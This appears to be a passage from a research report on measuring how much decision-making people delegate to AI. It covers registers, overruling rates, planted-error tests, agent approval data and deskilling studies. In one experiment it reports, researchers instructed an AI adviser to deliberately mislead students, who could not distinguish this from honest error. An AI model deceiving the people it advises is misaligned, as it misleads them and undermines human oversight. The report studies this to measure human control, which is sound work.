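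Business surveys can cover firms regardless of which AI system they use, which AI companies' own data can't do. But the surveys mostly ask whether a firm uses AI at all, so a bakery whose owner drafts emails with a chatbot counts the same as an insurer whose AI system settles every claim. They therefore measure how widely AI has spread but provide very little information about the share of decisions delegated to it.

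Survey results also become hard to compare when the wording changes. Until late 2025, the US Census Bureau asked firms whether they had used AI in producing goods or services during the previous two weeks. It then began asking about use in any business function, and the share of firms answering yes rose from about 10% to about 17%. The increase was largely due to the new question, so joining the two series would exaggerate the growth in adoption.

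Government registers of algorithms are the most promising source of data on public decisions, because they list the decision each system is for. The Netherlands opened a public register in December 2022. The United States publishes yearly inventories of the AI uses that federal agencies report, and the 2024 inventory listed more than 1,700. In the United Kingdom, public bodies use a form called the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard to describe a tool and its part in their decisions.

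A register counts systems, however, and one entry may cover ten decisions a year or ten million. The Dutch register also includes simple rule-based programs that few people would call AI, so its length doesn't measure delegation to AI. The British form is more useful here because it has questions about how often staff use the tool, what a person decides or reviews, and how someone affected can appeal. With complete answers, a researcher could fill in a table like the one for the benefits office.

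Complete answers are hard to get. Central government departments have had to use the British standard since early 2024, but in November of that year the *Guardian* reported that no Whitehall department had yet registered a tool. Departments have published records since then, so a rise in the number of entries may only mean that officials have registered tools already in use. If registers recorded when each system came into use as well as when it was entered, researchers could reconstruct the history and separate new systems from late reports. The American inventories leave out the Department of Defense and the intelligence agencies, which make some of the least reversible decisions.

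### Ask whether heavy use means less choice

Even a perfect estimate of delegation would not show whether the delegation was a loss. People delegate partly to free themselves for things they care about more, and AI lets some people do work that was previously closed to them. Anthropic's coding study describes an accountant who has never used Python but knows exactly which rules a monthly reconciliation script must enforce and notices when the script mishandles a case. The accountant delegates nearly all the programming decisions to Claude and gains an option that used to require hiring a programmer.

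The study's wider results support the objection to some extent. A typical prompt from a user Claude rated a novice at the task led to about five actions, compared with about 12 for an expert. Novices reached a verified success in 15% of sessions, compared with 28% to 33% for users rated intermediate or better. The users who got Claude to do the most per instruction were therefore those who understood the problem best. But Claude inferred expertise from the same transcripts, partly from how precisely the user gave directions, so some of the link may be built into the rating.

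For its June edition, Anthropic linked a survey of about 9,700 users to samples of their sessions. Respondents who automated more were more optimistic about AI's effect on their pay, job security and autonomy over the coming year, and they reported learning as much as the others. But the respondents were regular users who chose to answer, and about 30% worked in computing and mathematical occupations, which make up 4% of American jobs. Anthropic acknowledges that people's skills can erode even while they report learning more.

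The objection shows that a high share is not a loss in itself. It is less reassuring about society, because the accountant keeps the new option only as long as some supplier provides it on acceptable terms. Retained choice depends on whether people could still have decided otherwise, and usage data barely measure this. For example, a second accountant who accepts whatever the script produces could have the same share of delegated decisions as the first.

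Interviews can tell the two apart, which is why some researchers suggest pairing them with usage data. Useful questions for someone who delegates heavily would include:

- Who drew up the options, and could you have added one?
- Which of these decisions did you make yourself two years ago?
- Which would you take back if you could, and what stops you?
- If the supplier withdrew tomorrow, who would make this decision next week?

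An Anthropic study from November 2026 illustrates what interviews can add to usage logs. Its researchers interviewed 58 of the company's customers over two months, according to HeadTopics' *AI導入事例の多くはコスト削減ではなく生産性の向上と加速によって価値を生み出しており*, a Japanese news summary. One law firm had AI write the first drafts of some documents and found that its junior lawyers were losing the chance to learn by drafting, so it had juniors and senior lawyers correct the AI drafts together. Usage logs would show the same drafts with or without that change. But because all the interviewees were Anthropic customers, firms that tried AI and gave it up are probably missing.

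Interviews still depend on what people notice, so they miss options that an AI system left off the list. A researcher who spends two weeks in a benefits office can find those options by comparing the AI system's list with what the law allows. The researcher can also record the decisions of officials and AI systems in the same units, which gives the denominator that company logs lack. Field studies are slow and cover one office at a time, so they can't replace usage data.

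To learn how to interpret automation figures, a tracker could study the 20 offices with the highest automation and the 20 with the lowest. If the highly automated offices had as many workable alternatives as the others, the tracker should stop presenting a rise in automation among offices of that kind as a warning.

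## Check whether people still settle the outcome

When an official signs an AI system's recommendation, the records name the official as the person who decided, whether the official studied the file and agreed or signed it unread. In the benefits office example, the AI system settled 600 of 1,000 claims by itself and officials signed its recommendations on another 300. The signatures alone don't show whether the officials would have signed anything, in which case the AI system settled 900 claims in practice, or would have refused every bad recommendation, in which case it settled 600.

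Better evidence would show that the outcome depends on what the person thinks, for example that a claim would have gone the other way if the official had disagreed. A tracker can check the rules to see whose agreement is enough, and check behaviour to see whether people use the power the rules give them.

### Count the groups that can settle a decision

Moon and Boudreaux start from the rules. Their model uses social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups reach decisions, and its basic unit is the decisive coalition, a group whose agreement is enough to settle a decision whatever the others want. A coalition is minimal if it stops being decisive when any one member leaves. They propose three metrics:

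- the distribution of decisive coalitions, or which groups can settle decisions
- the size of the minimal coalitions
- the make-up of the minimal coalitions, such as how many members are people and how many are AI systems.

When five people vote by majority, any three of them can settle the outcome, so there are 10 minimal coalitions, all human. If two AI systems also get one vote each, a majority is four of seven, and there are 35 minimal coalitions. Only 5 of these consist entirely of people. Another 20 contain three people and one AI system, and 10 contain two people and both AI systems.

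| Committee | Votes needed | Minimal coalitions | All-human coalitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five people | 3 | 10 | 10 |
| Three people | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Five people and two AI systems | 4 | 35 | 5 |
| Three people and two AI systems | 3 | 10 | 1 |
| Five people voting on a list that an AI system drew up | 3 | 10 | 10 |

Moon and Boudreaux describe three ways people lose influence. In human disenfranchisement, fewer people take part in the decision, as when the committee shrinks from five people to three. In AI enfranchisement, AI systems gain a say, as when two join the five people. Replacing two of the five people with AI systems does both. In agenda control, AI systems shape which options reach the people who choose, as in the last row.

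The model also has an end state, in which a single minimal coalition is decisive for every choice and nobody outside it can affect any decision. The definition doesn't require the coalition to include an AI, so a single human ruler would fit it too.

The number of coalitions is a poor guide to how close the end state is. Giving two AI systems a vote raises the number from 10 to 35, further from one, even though people have lost influence. Replacing two people with AI systems leaves the number at 10 and the size at three, but only one of those 10 coalitions is still all human. The make-up of the coalitions is therefore the most useful of the three metrics.

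Moon and Boudreaux recommend that policymakers consider requiring a minimum human presence in decisive coalitions for areas such as the military and critical infrastructure. The minimum would have to be fairly high to matter. In the committee with five people and two AI systems, every decisive coalition already contains at least two people, so a rule requiring one would change nothing.

The counts also treat the two AI systems as separate voters. If both run on the same model and always vote together, they decide the matter whenever the people split three to two, and the people decide it only when at least four of them agree. If each person is equally likely to vote either way, a three-to-two split occurs in 20 of the 32 possible combinations of votes, or 62.5% of the time.

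### Look for options that never reach the vote

The first and last rows of the table have the same numbers, but their committees may have very different amounts of choice. Suppose the office's AI system is failing and the five-person committee has to decide how to respond. Four members would prefer to give the casework back to officials if anyone raised the idea. The AI system that prepares the meeting lists only two options, repairing the system or buying a newer one, and the committee votes unanimously for the newer one. Every winning group was human, but the committee never considered the option that four members would have preferred.

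Moon and Boudreaux treat agenda control as a way people can lose influence, so the problem is with counting votes rather than with the idea of a coalition. One fix is to treat whoever draws up the list of options as a coalition of one that can defeat any option by leaving it out, unless members can add options and sometimes do.

An office can estimate how often AI-drafted lists of options change a committee's decisions. For one decision in 20, a committee member writes down the options before seeing the AI system's list, and the committee then chooses from both lists combined. If in 3 of 40 such decisions the committee chooses an option that was only on the member's list, then AI-drafted lists are probably changing about 7.5% of its other decisions. The test gets weaker over time, because a member who has read hundreds of AI-drafted lists may start to think of the same options.

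### Compare overruling with what people would have decided

Most decisions don't involve a vote. An official accepts or rejects a recommendation, and formally the official alone decides the outcome. For these cases, Boudreaux suggested in his interview with RAND that trackers follow how often people override AI recommendations, how much time they have to decide, and whether an AI system's authority covers one task or many.

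The raw rate of overruling can be misleading because it doesn't account for how often officials disagree with the AI system. Suppose officials in each of two offices overrule 20 of 1,000 recommendations, a rate of 2%. In the first office, they would have reached a different answer on their own in 25 cases, so they stood by their view in 80% of them. In the second, they would have differed in 200 cases and stood by their view in only 10%.

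Telling the offices apart requires knowing what people would have decided without the recommendation. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) describes two ways to find out. The direct way is to record each person's answer before showing them the AI system's, then measure how often people switch to the system's answer when the two differ, separately for right and wrong advice. Where no first answers exist, researchers can compare people who got advice with a similar group who didn't. An office could do this by sending a random sample of claims to officials with the recommendation hidden.

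Whether people overrule wrong recommendations rather than correct ones matters as much as how often they overrule recommendations at all. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people with some experience of buying or evaluating used cars to judge whether asking prices were reasonable. Each person saw 16 listings with advice from an AI model, which the researchers had set up to be right on exactly 75% of them. Participants overruled correct advice in 20.8% of all cases and wrong advice in 9.7%, for a total of 30.5%.

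These participants rejected 28% of the correct advice (20.8 / 75) and 39% of the wrong advice (9.7 / 25), so they were only slightly better than chance at telling the two apart. They were right 64% of the time, and would have been right 75% of the time if they had accepted all the advice. Yet their overall rejection rate of 30% would look like healthy independence on a dashboard.

An employer who saw such figures would have good reason to discourage overruling. Accuracy would go up, and after a few years the staff might no longer expect to say no. A series of sensible decisions could thus remove people's influence without anyone intending it. However, Mishra and colleagues tested members of the public on a low-stakes task, and experienced officials may do better.

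### Plant errors and count how many people catch

In a working office, nobody knows at the time which recommendations are wrong. The office can add some that it knows to be wrong, count how many of these its officials reject, and withdraw any they accept before those affect anyone.

An official who rejects everything catches every planted error, so the catch rate needs to be corrected for how often the same officials reject good recommendations. The simplest correction is to subtract that rate. For the used-car buyers, that gives 39% − 28% = 11 points, where zero would mean they couldn't tell good advice from bad. Similarly, *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) lists an experiment that mixed invented answers with correct ones in a difficult quiz, and scored people's ability to tell them apart separately from their general tendency to accept or reject answers.

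The catch rate is imprecise when there are few planted errors. If officials catch 12 out of 20, the rate is 60%, but the 95% margin of error is about 21 points. Reducing the margin to 10 points takes about 100 planted errors, so a small office may need a year to get a usable estimate.

Experiments suggest people catch fewer errors than they might expect. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had 123 psychology students answer 30 questions on science, logic and probability, then discuss five of them with an AI model. The researchers told the model which answer to argue for. On the first four questions, it argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the group, and students learned the correct answer after each conversation. On the fifth, it always disagreed with the student.

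For the fifth question, the researchers picked one that each student was unsure about. The model persuaded 95% of the students for whom it had always been right and 61% of those for whom it had been wrong four times in a row. The researchers estimated that about 40% would have switched by chance, so the rate was well above chance even after four errors.

Whether people relied more on helpful assistants than on consistently wrong ones depended mostly on feedback. Across four experiments, Jones and colleagues found that people who learned the correct answers relied on helpful assistants 67% of the time and on consistently wrong ones 21% of the time. Without feedback, the consistently wrong assistant persuaded people 48% of the time and the helpful one 38%, but the researchers concluded that the two were equally persuasive.

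Planted errors are therefore useful for training as well as measurement, because officials quickly learn where they went wrong. Ordinary work often doesn't give them such quick feedback. It may take years to find out whether a tax reform or a change of supplier was a good decision, and many such decisions are hard to reverse.

People can also catch an AI system's errors without recognising that it has other aims. Students in the first experiment noticed that the always-wrong adviser was often wrong, but they rated honest mistakes and deliberate deception as about equally likely explanations (5.7 and 5.9 on a seven-point scale), although the researchers had instructed the adviser to mislead them.

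Other experiments have found both more and less overreliance:

- *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) tested people on questions where the AI model had low confidence. People who saw its suggestions adopted 77% of the correct ones and 61% of the wrong ones. Those who answered smaller parts of each question without seeing the model's answers didn't show the same pattern.
- *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) covers rulings that courts make when a defendant doesn't respond. Reviewers followed some wrong recommendations but caught most of them, and gained more accuracy from the correct recommendations than they lost to the wrong ones.
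- *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) studied teams in a question-answering contest. AI advice misled teams in only 1.7% of the cases where they had started with the right answer, and they missed 3.9% of their chances to benefit from it. When AI systems agreed on a wrong answer, the share of teams misled rose above 10%.

The court reviewers checked each legal requirement separately, which probably made errors easier to find. Overreliance on advice therefore seems to depend a good deal on how easily people can check it, and an office shouldn't assume its reviewers will catch errors at the rate measured in another kind of work.

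Mishra and colleagues showed participants separate assessments based on a car's photographs and on its specifications. People followed the advice more when the two assessments agreed, although the advice was no more likely to be right. Showing the separate assessments also cut the share of wrong advice that people overruled from 42% to 36%. An office that asks several AI systems for a second opinion may therefore overrule AI advice less often without making better decisions, especially if the systems share a model and make the same mistakes.

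### Check the time taken and whether reversals happen

An official who signs 300 recommendations in a seven-hour day has 84 seconds for each. If reading a file properly takes 10 minutes, the official can't have reviewed most of them. The office can find out how long a review takes by timing a few officials who handle the same kind of claim without a recommendation.

Too little time on a file rules out a real review, but a long time doesn't prove that one took place, because people leave files open while they do something else. Averages can also hide rushed reviews. An official who spends an hour on each of five difficult claims and 20 seconds on each of 95 others averages more than three minutes a claim.

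When an official overrules the AI system, the decision also has to take effect. In many offices, the system that recommends an award also issues the payment, so the decision has to pass through it. The office can take 50 refusals that officials overruled and check a month later how many of the claimants were paid. It should check again at the next renewal, because the system may refuse the same claimants again.

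Because these steps multiply, most of an AI system's errors can go uncorrected even when no single rate looks alarming. If officials notice 60% of wrong recommendations, overrule 90% of those they notice, and have 70% of their overrulings carried out, the office corrects only about 38% of the errors (0.6 × 0.9 × 0.7). Reporting all three rates also shows where to intervene, because better training won't help if the payment system doesn't carry out officials' decisions.

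### Decide what fewer approvals mean

Coding agents provide some of the best public data on how people supervise AI systems at work. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports on millions of interactions with the company's models, including sessions with Claude Code. By default, the agent asks the user to approve each action, but users can turn on automatic approval. Users with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% for those with about 750 sessions. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (stretches of work from when the agent starts until it stops), compared with about 5% for users with around 10 sessions.

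Anthropic interprets this mainly as a change in how people supervise. New users check every step, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. Data on the company's own staff fit this interpretation. Between August and December 2025, human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3, while Claude Code's success rate on the staff's hardest tasks doubled. Anthropic therefore argues against rules that require people to approve every action, which it says would add friction without necessarily making anyone safer.

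Experienced users may instead be giving up control, and interrupting more for reasons that have little to do with oversight. Anthropic acknowledges that they may take on harder tasks, which need more human input. Users provided missing technical context or corrections in only 32% of interruptions, while 17% happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. If the 32% holds for experienced users, they interrupt to add context or correct the agent in about 3% of turns.

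The two headline figures don't show which reading is right. Suppose experienced users approve everything automatically in 40% of their sessions, and all sessions have the same number of turns. If they interrupted 15% of turns in the other 60% of sessions and never interrupted an automatic one, the overall rate would still be 9% (0.6 × 15%). A tracker needs the interruption rate within automatically approved sessions, preferably along with the share of planted errors that users catch there.

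For software, Anthropic's reading is plausible, because people can run code and see whether it works. But Anthropic says the shift may be slower or take a different form where checking a result requires as much expertise as producing it. Among businesses that build Claude into their own products, Anthropic also found less supervision of harder work, with some form of human involvement in 87% of the agent's actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones. Both figures are upper limits, because Claude classified the actions and sometimes identified human involvement where there was none.

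Claude Code also stops to ask questions more often than users interrupt it, and the gap widens on complex tasks. Its most common reason for stopping, at 35% of stops, is to offer the user a choice between approaches it has proposed. The user makes a real choice, but from a list Claude drew up, so a record of these choices would need the same check for missing options as the committee's list.

### Look for influence on personal decisions

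Many of the decisions that AI systems influence have no signature or log at all. Someone asks a chatbot whether to leave their partner, then does it or doesn't. *Who's in Charge?*, published in January 2026, looked for signs of lost control in such conversations. It defines three ways in which a conversation could lead people to act against their own values or on false beliefs:

- Reality distortion: the user could come away with false beliefs, for example because the AI system confirms that strangers are conspiring against them.
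- Value judgement distortion: the user hands moral judgements to the AI system, such as whether a partner is a bad person.
- Action distortion: the user hands over decisions or actions that depend on personal values, such as what to say in a break-up message.

The researchers also recorded four factors that might make these more likely: treating the AI system as an authority, emotional attachment to it, dependence on it in daily life, and vulnerability, such as a mental health crisis.

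The study analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. A small model filtered out clearly irrelevant conversations, and a larger one rated the rest from "none" to "severe". More than 95% of the larger model's ratings were within one level of a human's. That is a lenient test on a four-level scale, since a rating of "moderate" counts as a match for "severe".

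Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, severe potential for reality distortion, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. Users showed severe vulnerability in about 1 in 300 conversations. The researchers also found signs that harm had occurred, such as a user acting on a false belief or regretting a message the AI system had written, in 0.048% of conversations for reality distortion and 0.018% for action distortion. They found none for value judgements.

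Moderate or severe potential varied widely by subject, appearing in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, about 5% of those about health or society, and under 1% of those about software. Software made up about 40% of all conversations, so the overall rate could fall simply because more people started coding with Claude. A tracker should report the rate for each subject separately.

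In a separate sample of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential got a higher share of positive ratings than average, while those in which users showed signs of regretting an action got a lower share. User satisfaction surveys are therefore a poor substitute for checking who decided.

The study covers only one company's assistant. It also looks at each conversation separately, so it can detect harm only if the user mentions it in the same conversation. Someone who ends a relationship on Claude's advice and regrets it a month later wouldn't be counted, so the rates of actual harm are probably too low. The rates of potential harm, however, probably overstate actual losses. As the researchers point out, a doctor has the same potential to mislead a patient, and that becomes a loss only if the doctor's actions don't serve the patient's interests.

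The researchers published their categories and prompts, so other AI companies could apply them to their own conversations. The best addition would be to follow consenting users for several months and ask what they did after each important conversation, whether they had considered anything the AI hadn't suggested, and whether they would make the same choice again.

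## Test whether people can do the work without AI

An official who overrules an AI system has to know what a correct decision looks like, and a hospital that drops its AI supplier needs people who can do the work in the meantime. Ordinary performance figures don't show whether people still have these abilities, because they measure work done with AI's help. A withdrawal test takes the AI away and measures how people perform.

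### Design the test

The benefits office could test its officials in five steps:

1. Before the AI system arrives, officials assess a set of claims whose correct outcome the office already knows.
2. Some officials, chosen at random, then work with the AI system for long enough to get used to it.
3. The office takes the system away and gives those officials a new set of claims of the same difficulty.
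4. The other officials, who never had the system, take both tests on the same dates.
5. The office compares the groups on an outcome that matters to claimants, such as the share of claims decided correctly.

Suppose the officials who used AI go from 80% correct to 72%, and the others go from 80% to 77% because new rules have made claims harder. The loss due to AI is the difference between the two changes:

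(72 − 80) − (77 − 80) = −5 points

Without the comparison group, the office would have blamed AI for all eight points.

A second withdrawal test a few weeks later, with the AI still off, would show whether the loss lasts. If officials are back at 77% after two weeks of practice, the office could return to human assessment quickly. If they are still at 72% after three months, the office would need to retrain them or hire new staff.

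### Separate losing a skill from never acquiring it

*Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* distinguishes three risks to people's ability to work without AI. Deskilling is losing a skill one has. Never-skilling is failing to develop a skill because AI does the work that people would have learned it from. Mis-skilling is learning something wrong from an AI system's errors.

A before-and-after test can detect deskilling but not never-skilling, since a new recruit has no earlier skill to lose. To detect never-skilling, the office has to compare people at the same point in their careers, such as officials with three years' experience who trained with AI and others who trained without it. That comparison gets harder every year because fewer people train without AI.

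Never-skilling can also cause an organisation to lose a skill even when no individual member loses it. Suppose an office has 100 officials who can all assess claims without AI. Each year five of them retire, and the office replaces them with recruits who have only ever worked with AI. After ten years, half the staff can't do the work without AI, but the remaining original officials would all still pass a withdrawal test. Testing a random sample of all current staff would reveal the change.

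### Weigh the Polish colonoscopy study

The best-known field evidence of deskilling comes from medicine. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk et al., 2025) covers four Polish centres that introduced AI in late 2021. The AI marks possible growths on the screen while a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. After its introduction, it was on some days and off on others. The study compares examinations from the three months before AI arrived with those from AI-off days in the following three months, leaving out each centre's first 100 examinations after the change.

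The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The outcome was the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. This rate is a good measure because patients whose doctors have higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later.

Without AI, the doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%) before the change and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) after it, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex, and the rate fell at all four centres. Marcin Romańczyk, one of the lead researchers, told Fortune (2025) that the result surprised him, and he suggested that overreliance on AI was part of the cause.

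The study has a baseline and an outcome that matters, but no group of doctors who never had AI, so anything else that changed that winter could have caused some or all of the fall. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres took more patients from their waiting lists as a result. The number of examinations, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. The later patients were slightly younger, and the reason for the examination is missing in 37% of cases, so the adjustment may have missed other differences.

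Doctors with nearly twice as many patients may also have hurried, which would lower detection just as a loss of skill would. The usual check is withdrawal time, the time a doctor spends inspecting the bowel while pulling the camera out, but the researchers had no data on it.

*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) summarises another criticism, that the study's secondary outcomes are hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill. The number of adenomas found per examination fell from 0.54 to 0.43, but the drop was not statistically significant. Doctors found advanced adenomas, the kind most likely to become cancer, at almost exactly the same rate before and after. The centres with the highest detection rates at the start also had the largest falls, which may partly be chance, since an unusually good three months tends to be followed by a more ordinary three.

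On days with AI, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients. This was also below the 28.4% from before AI was introduced, although AI raised detection by about eight points on average in earlier randomised trials. The drop could be because doctors had lost some of their skill, or because the newer patients had fewer adenomas to find.

In a letter to the journal published under the study's own title, Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) interpreted the finding differently. They argued that when a tool reliably does part of a task, clinicians practise that part less and turn their attention elsewhere, for example to exposing more of the bowel wall. They call this skill reallocation and consider it unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the abilities people need when the AI is missing or wrong. Replying to the letters, Budzyń and colleagues described their study as "hypothesis-generating"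 and asked for trials with better controls. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, also describes the finding as a signal from a single study whose design leaves room for other explanations.

Centres that did not adopt AI that winter would have been a useful comparison, because the suspension of screening affected them too.

### Compare it with the Norwegian trial

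A Norwegian trial published in June 2026 came closer to a true withdrawal of AI. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again, aiming for at least 100 examinations in each phase. Before the trial, six of the doctors had done more than 1,000 colonoscopies and the other seven had done between 100 and 1,000.

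The trial measured a different outcome, the share of examinations in which the doctor found at least one polyp 5 mm or larger. The table shows the results of both studies. The intervals for the Norwegian rows are simple calculations from the published counts.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Without AI again | Change without AI, in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, 19 experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% | −6.0 (−10.5 to −1.6) |
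| Norway, 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% | −1.1 (−4.9 to +2.7) |
| Norway, 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% | +4.5 (−1.1 to +10.1) |

For the experienced Norwegian doctors, the figures come from 304 examinations with a polyp out of 1,075 before AI and 284 out of 1,045 after it. The standard error of the change is:

√(0.283 × 0.717 / 1,075 + 0.272 × 0.728 / 1,045) = 0.0194, or 1.94 points

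Multiplying the standard error by 1.96 gives a margin of 3.8 points around −1.1. The interval includes zero, so the trial found no significant loss. It excludes a fall of six points but not one of four. This interval and the Polish one overlap between −4.9 and −1.6.

This calculation is rough. It doesn't adjust for differences between patients, and it treats every examination as independent even though the same six doctors did them all. Three of the six got worse and three got better. One doctor's rate rose from 14% to 28%, but that doctor did only 47 examinations in the last phase. Without that doctor, the group's fall would be 2.4 points instead of 1.1. Pedersen and colleagues adjusted for differences between doctors and also found no significant change for the experienced group.

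Small losses are hard to detect with samples of this size. A standard test needs about 800 examinations in each phase to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 28% to 22%, and nearly 8,000 to have the same chance of detecting a fall from 28% to 26%. If a study of this size finds no significant loss, that is evidence against a large loss, but a small one could still have occurred.

Both studies' findings could be right. The last phase of the Norwegian study came after AI had been permanently removed, while the Polish doctors were still switching between days with and without it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that deskilling may disappear after people stop using AI. Alternatively, doctors may have become worse only at spotting small growths. That would lower the Polish detection rate, which includes small adenomas, but would not affect the Norwegian measure, which leaves out polyps under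 5 mm. It would also explain why the Polish doctors found as many advanced adenomas as before.

The experienced Norwegian doctors found slightly fewer polyps while using AI, so they may never have come to rely on it. Their results are therefore weak evidence about people who use AI because it makes them much better at their jobs.

The less experienced doctors did benefit, but their rate without AI was almost the same after the trial as before it, once the researchers allowed for which doctors did the examinations (an odds ratio of 1.03, where 1 means no change). The unadjusted rate rose, mostly because three doctors whose rates were below the group's in both phases without AI did 25 examinations or fewer in the last phase.

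For doctors still learning, no change could itself be a loss, because they might have improved without AI in the 17 months, on average, between their first and last phases. They might also have levelled off, since other Norwegian research found that trainees' detection rates stayed flat after their first 300 colonoscopies. Only a comparison with trainees who never used AI could show whether they would have improved.

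A Japanese study by Okumura and colleagues found that doctors' detection without AI did not decline over three years. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* called this result reassuring. But Pedersen and colleagues point out that doctors may improve over three years for other reasons, which could hide a loss of skill due to AI.

### Read the short experiments for what they test

Experiments with members of the public have comparison groups, which the colonoscopy studies lack. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three such experiments with 1,222 participants in total. In the first, participants solved 12 fraction problems, and a randomly chosen group had GPT-5 in a sidebar. GPT-5 already had the solutions, so participants only needed to type "answer?" to get one. The researchers then removed GPT-5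 without warning and gave everyone three more problems.

People who had used AI solved 57% of those three problems and skipped 20%. The control group solved 74% and skipped 11%.

The 17-point gap is probably an overestimate. To remove people who couldn't do fractions, the researchers excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but people with AI could pass by copying answers. This rule and an attention check removed 26% of the control group but only 3% of the AI group, so fewer weak participants remained in the control group.

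The second experiment fixed this with a short test before anyone had AI. The exclusion rates were then nearly equal, and the gap shrank to six points (71% against 77%), or about one fewer correct answer for every six people on a three-problem test. The difference in skipping was no longer significant. A third experiment, on reading comprehension, found a gap of 13 points (76% against 89%) among 168 people.

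How people used the AI seemed to matter. In the second experiment, 61% of the AI group said they mainly asked for answers, and they solved 65% of the final problems. Those who asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as the control group. But participants chose how to use the AI, so those who asked for answers may have differed from the others in ways the first test didn't pick up.

Participants earned the same whether their answers were right or wrong. Someone who skips a fraction problem when a right answer earns nothing extra might solve it if a patient's dose depended on it. The experiments therefore measure a mixture of ability and willingness to try, but only a loss of ability would stop a hospital from coping without AI.

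Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, tested people on an unfamiliar task, which was to put six objects in the right order using logical clues. The 124 participants they analysed practised alone for about eight minutes, worked for 20 minutes with or without AI, and then did a final round alone. Each time participants asked the AI for help, it revealed the correct position of one object and they lost points. One group lost a small number of points per request, another lost more, and a third had no AI.

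The number of objects placed correctly per minute rose in all three groups, by 1.95 in the group without AI, 1.66 in the high-price group and 1.32 in the low-price group. The evidence for a difference between the group without AI and the low-price group is weak, because a gap that large would appear by chance nearly one time in ten if AI had no effect. Accuracy in the final round was the same in all three groups, although the low-price group took about 20 seconds longer per puzzle than the group without AI.

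The time people spent thinking alone predicted their improvement better than the number of times they asked for help. But the researchers didn't assign people to think alone for longer, so more motivated participants may have both thought alone for longer and improved more.

For a tracker, the most useful finding is that assisted performance predicts unaided skill poorly. When Wu and colleagues predicted final-round scores from scores in the AI phase, the predictions were too high for people who had asked for help and too low for the others. An organisation that judges its staff's abilities by their current output will make the same mistake.

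The design of the AI system can also affect how well people perform without it. In *Designing Against Deskilling*, Maier, Schwabe and colleagues (2026) gave some of the 704 participants in a fractions experiment regular feedback on how much they were relying on AI and what that meant for their learning. The feedback roughly halved their odds of asking for a complete answer and raised their odds of solving problems in the unaided test by about 50%. Awarding extra points for using less help had no detectable effect on either. The results of a withdrawal test on one AI product may therefore be a poor guide to another product, or to the same product after a redesign.

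### Don't stretch minutes into years

The four main studies have different gaps:

| Study | Baseline | Time with AI | Removal | Group without AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Budzyń and colleagues | Yes | About three months | On some days | No |
| Pedersen and colleagues | Yes | Months | Complete | No |
| Liu and colleagues, second experiment | Yes | Minutes | Complete | Yes |
| Wu and colleagues | Yes | 20 minutes | Complete | Yes |

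The studies with comparison groups lasted minutes, and the studies that lasted months had no comparison group. None covers years of use.

A session of about 15 minutes can show that AI caused a change in what people did immediately afterwards, and it can suggest a mechanism, such as missed practice or a new expectation of quick answers. It can't show skill decay, because adults who learned fractions at school don't forget them that quickly. Liu and colleagues tested people right after removing the AI, so the effect might have disappeared by the next day.

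The long-term effect can't be estimated by multiplying the effect of one session by the number of sessions. If every 15-minute session lowered the solve rate by another six points, someone who started at 77% would be unable to solve any problems after little more than three hours with AI. The effect of years of use could be far smaller than that if people recover between sessions or learn to ask for hints, or larger than any experiment has found if they gradually stop practising.

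An experiment could settle this by randomly assigning new recruits to train with or without AI and testing both groups without it every six months for several years. Employers could run it cheaply while they are still introducing AI in stages, because the teams that get AI last can serve as the comparison group.

### Learn from pilots

Autopilots have done much of the flying on airline routes for decades, so researchers have had a long time to study how automation affects pilots' skills. Margondai and colleagues summarise a 2014 study by Casner and colleagues, which found that automation left pilots' manual skills largely intact. Pilots did worse at the thinking that manual flying requires, including keeping track of the situation, diagnosing failures and deciding what to do next.

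The evidence is mixed. Budzyń and colleagues cite a 2016 study by Haslbeck and Hoermann as evidence that too much automation had also weakened pilots' manual skills. Skill probably depends on how much recent practice a pilot has had, so the effect may differ between airlines and routes.

If Casner and colleagues are right, a withdrawal test made up of routine tasks would miss the most important losses. Officials might still fill in an assessment form correctly but no longer notice that two records contradict each other. The test should include a few claims where something has gone wrong and the right next step isn't on the form.

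### Test organisations as well as people

A hospital can employ excellent doctors and still be unable to work without AI, because the rota, the records or the legal authority to decide all run through the system. Moon and Boudreaux's recommendation that organisations benchmark their ability to reverse course names three things to maintain. A tracker can turn each into something measurable:

- Human expertise: the number of staff who have passed an unaided test in the past year, and how many of them could teach others.
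- Institutional knowledge: the share of essential procedures that staff have carried out from the written instructions, without AI, in the past year.
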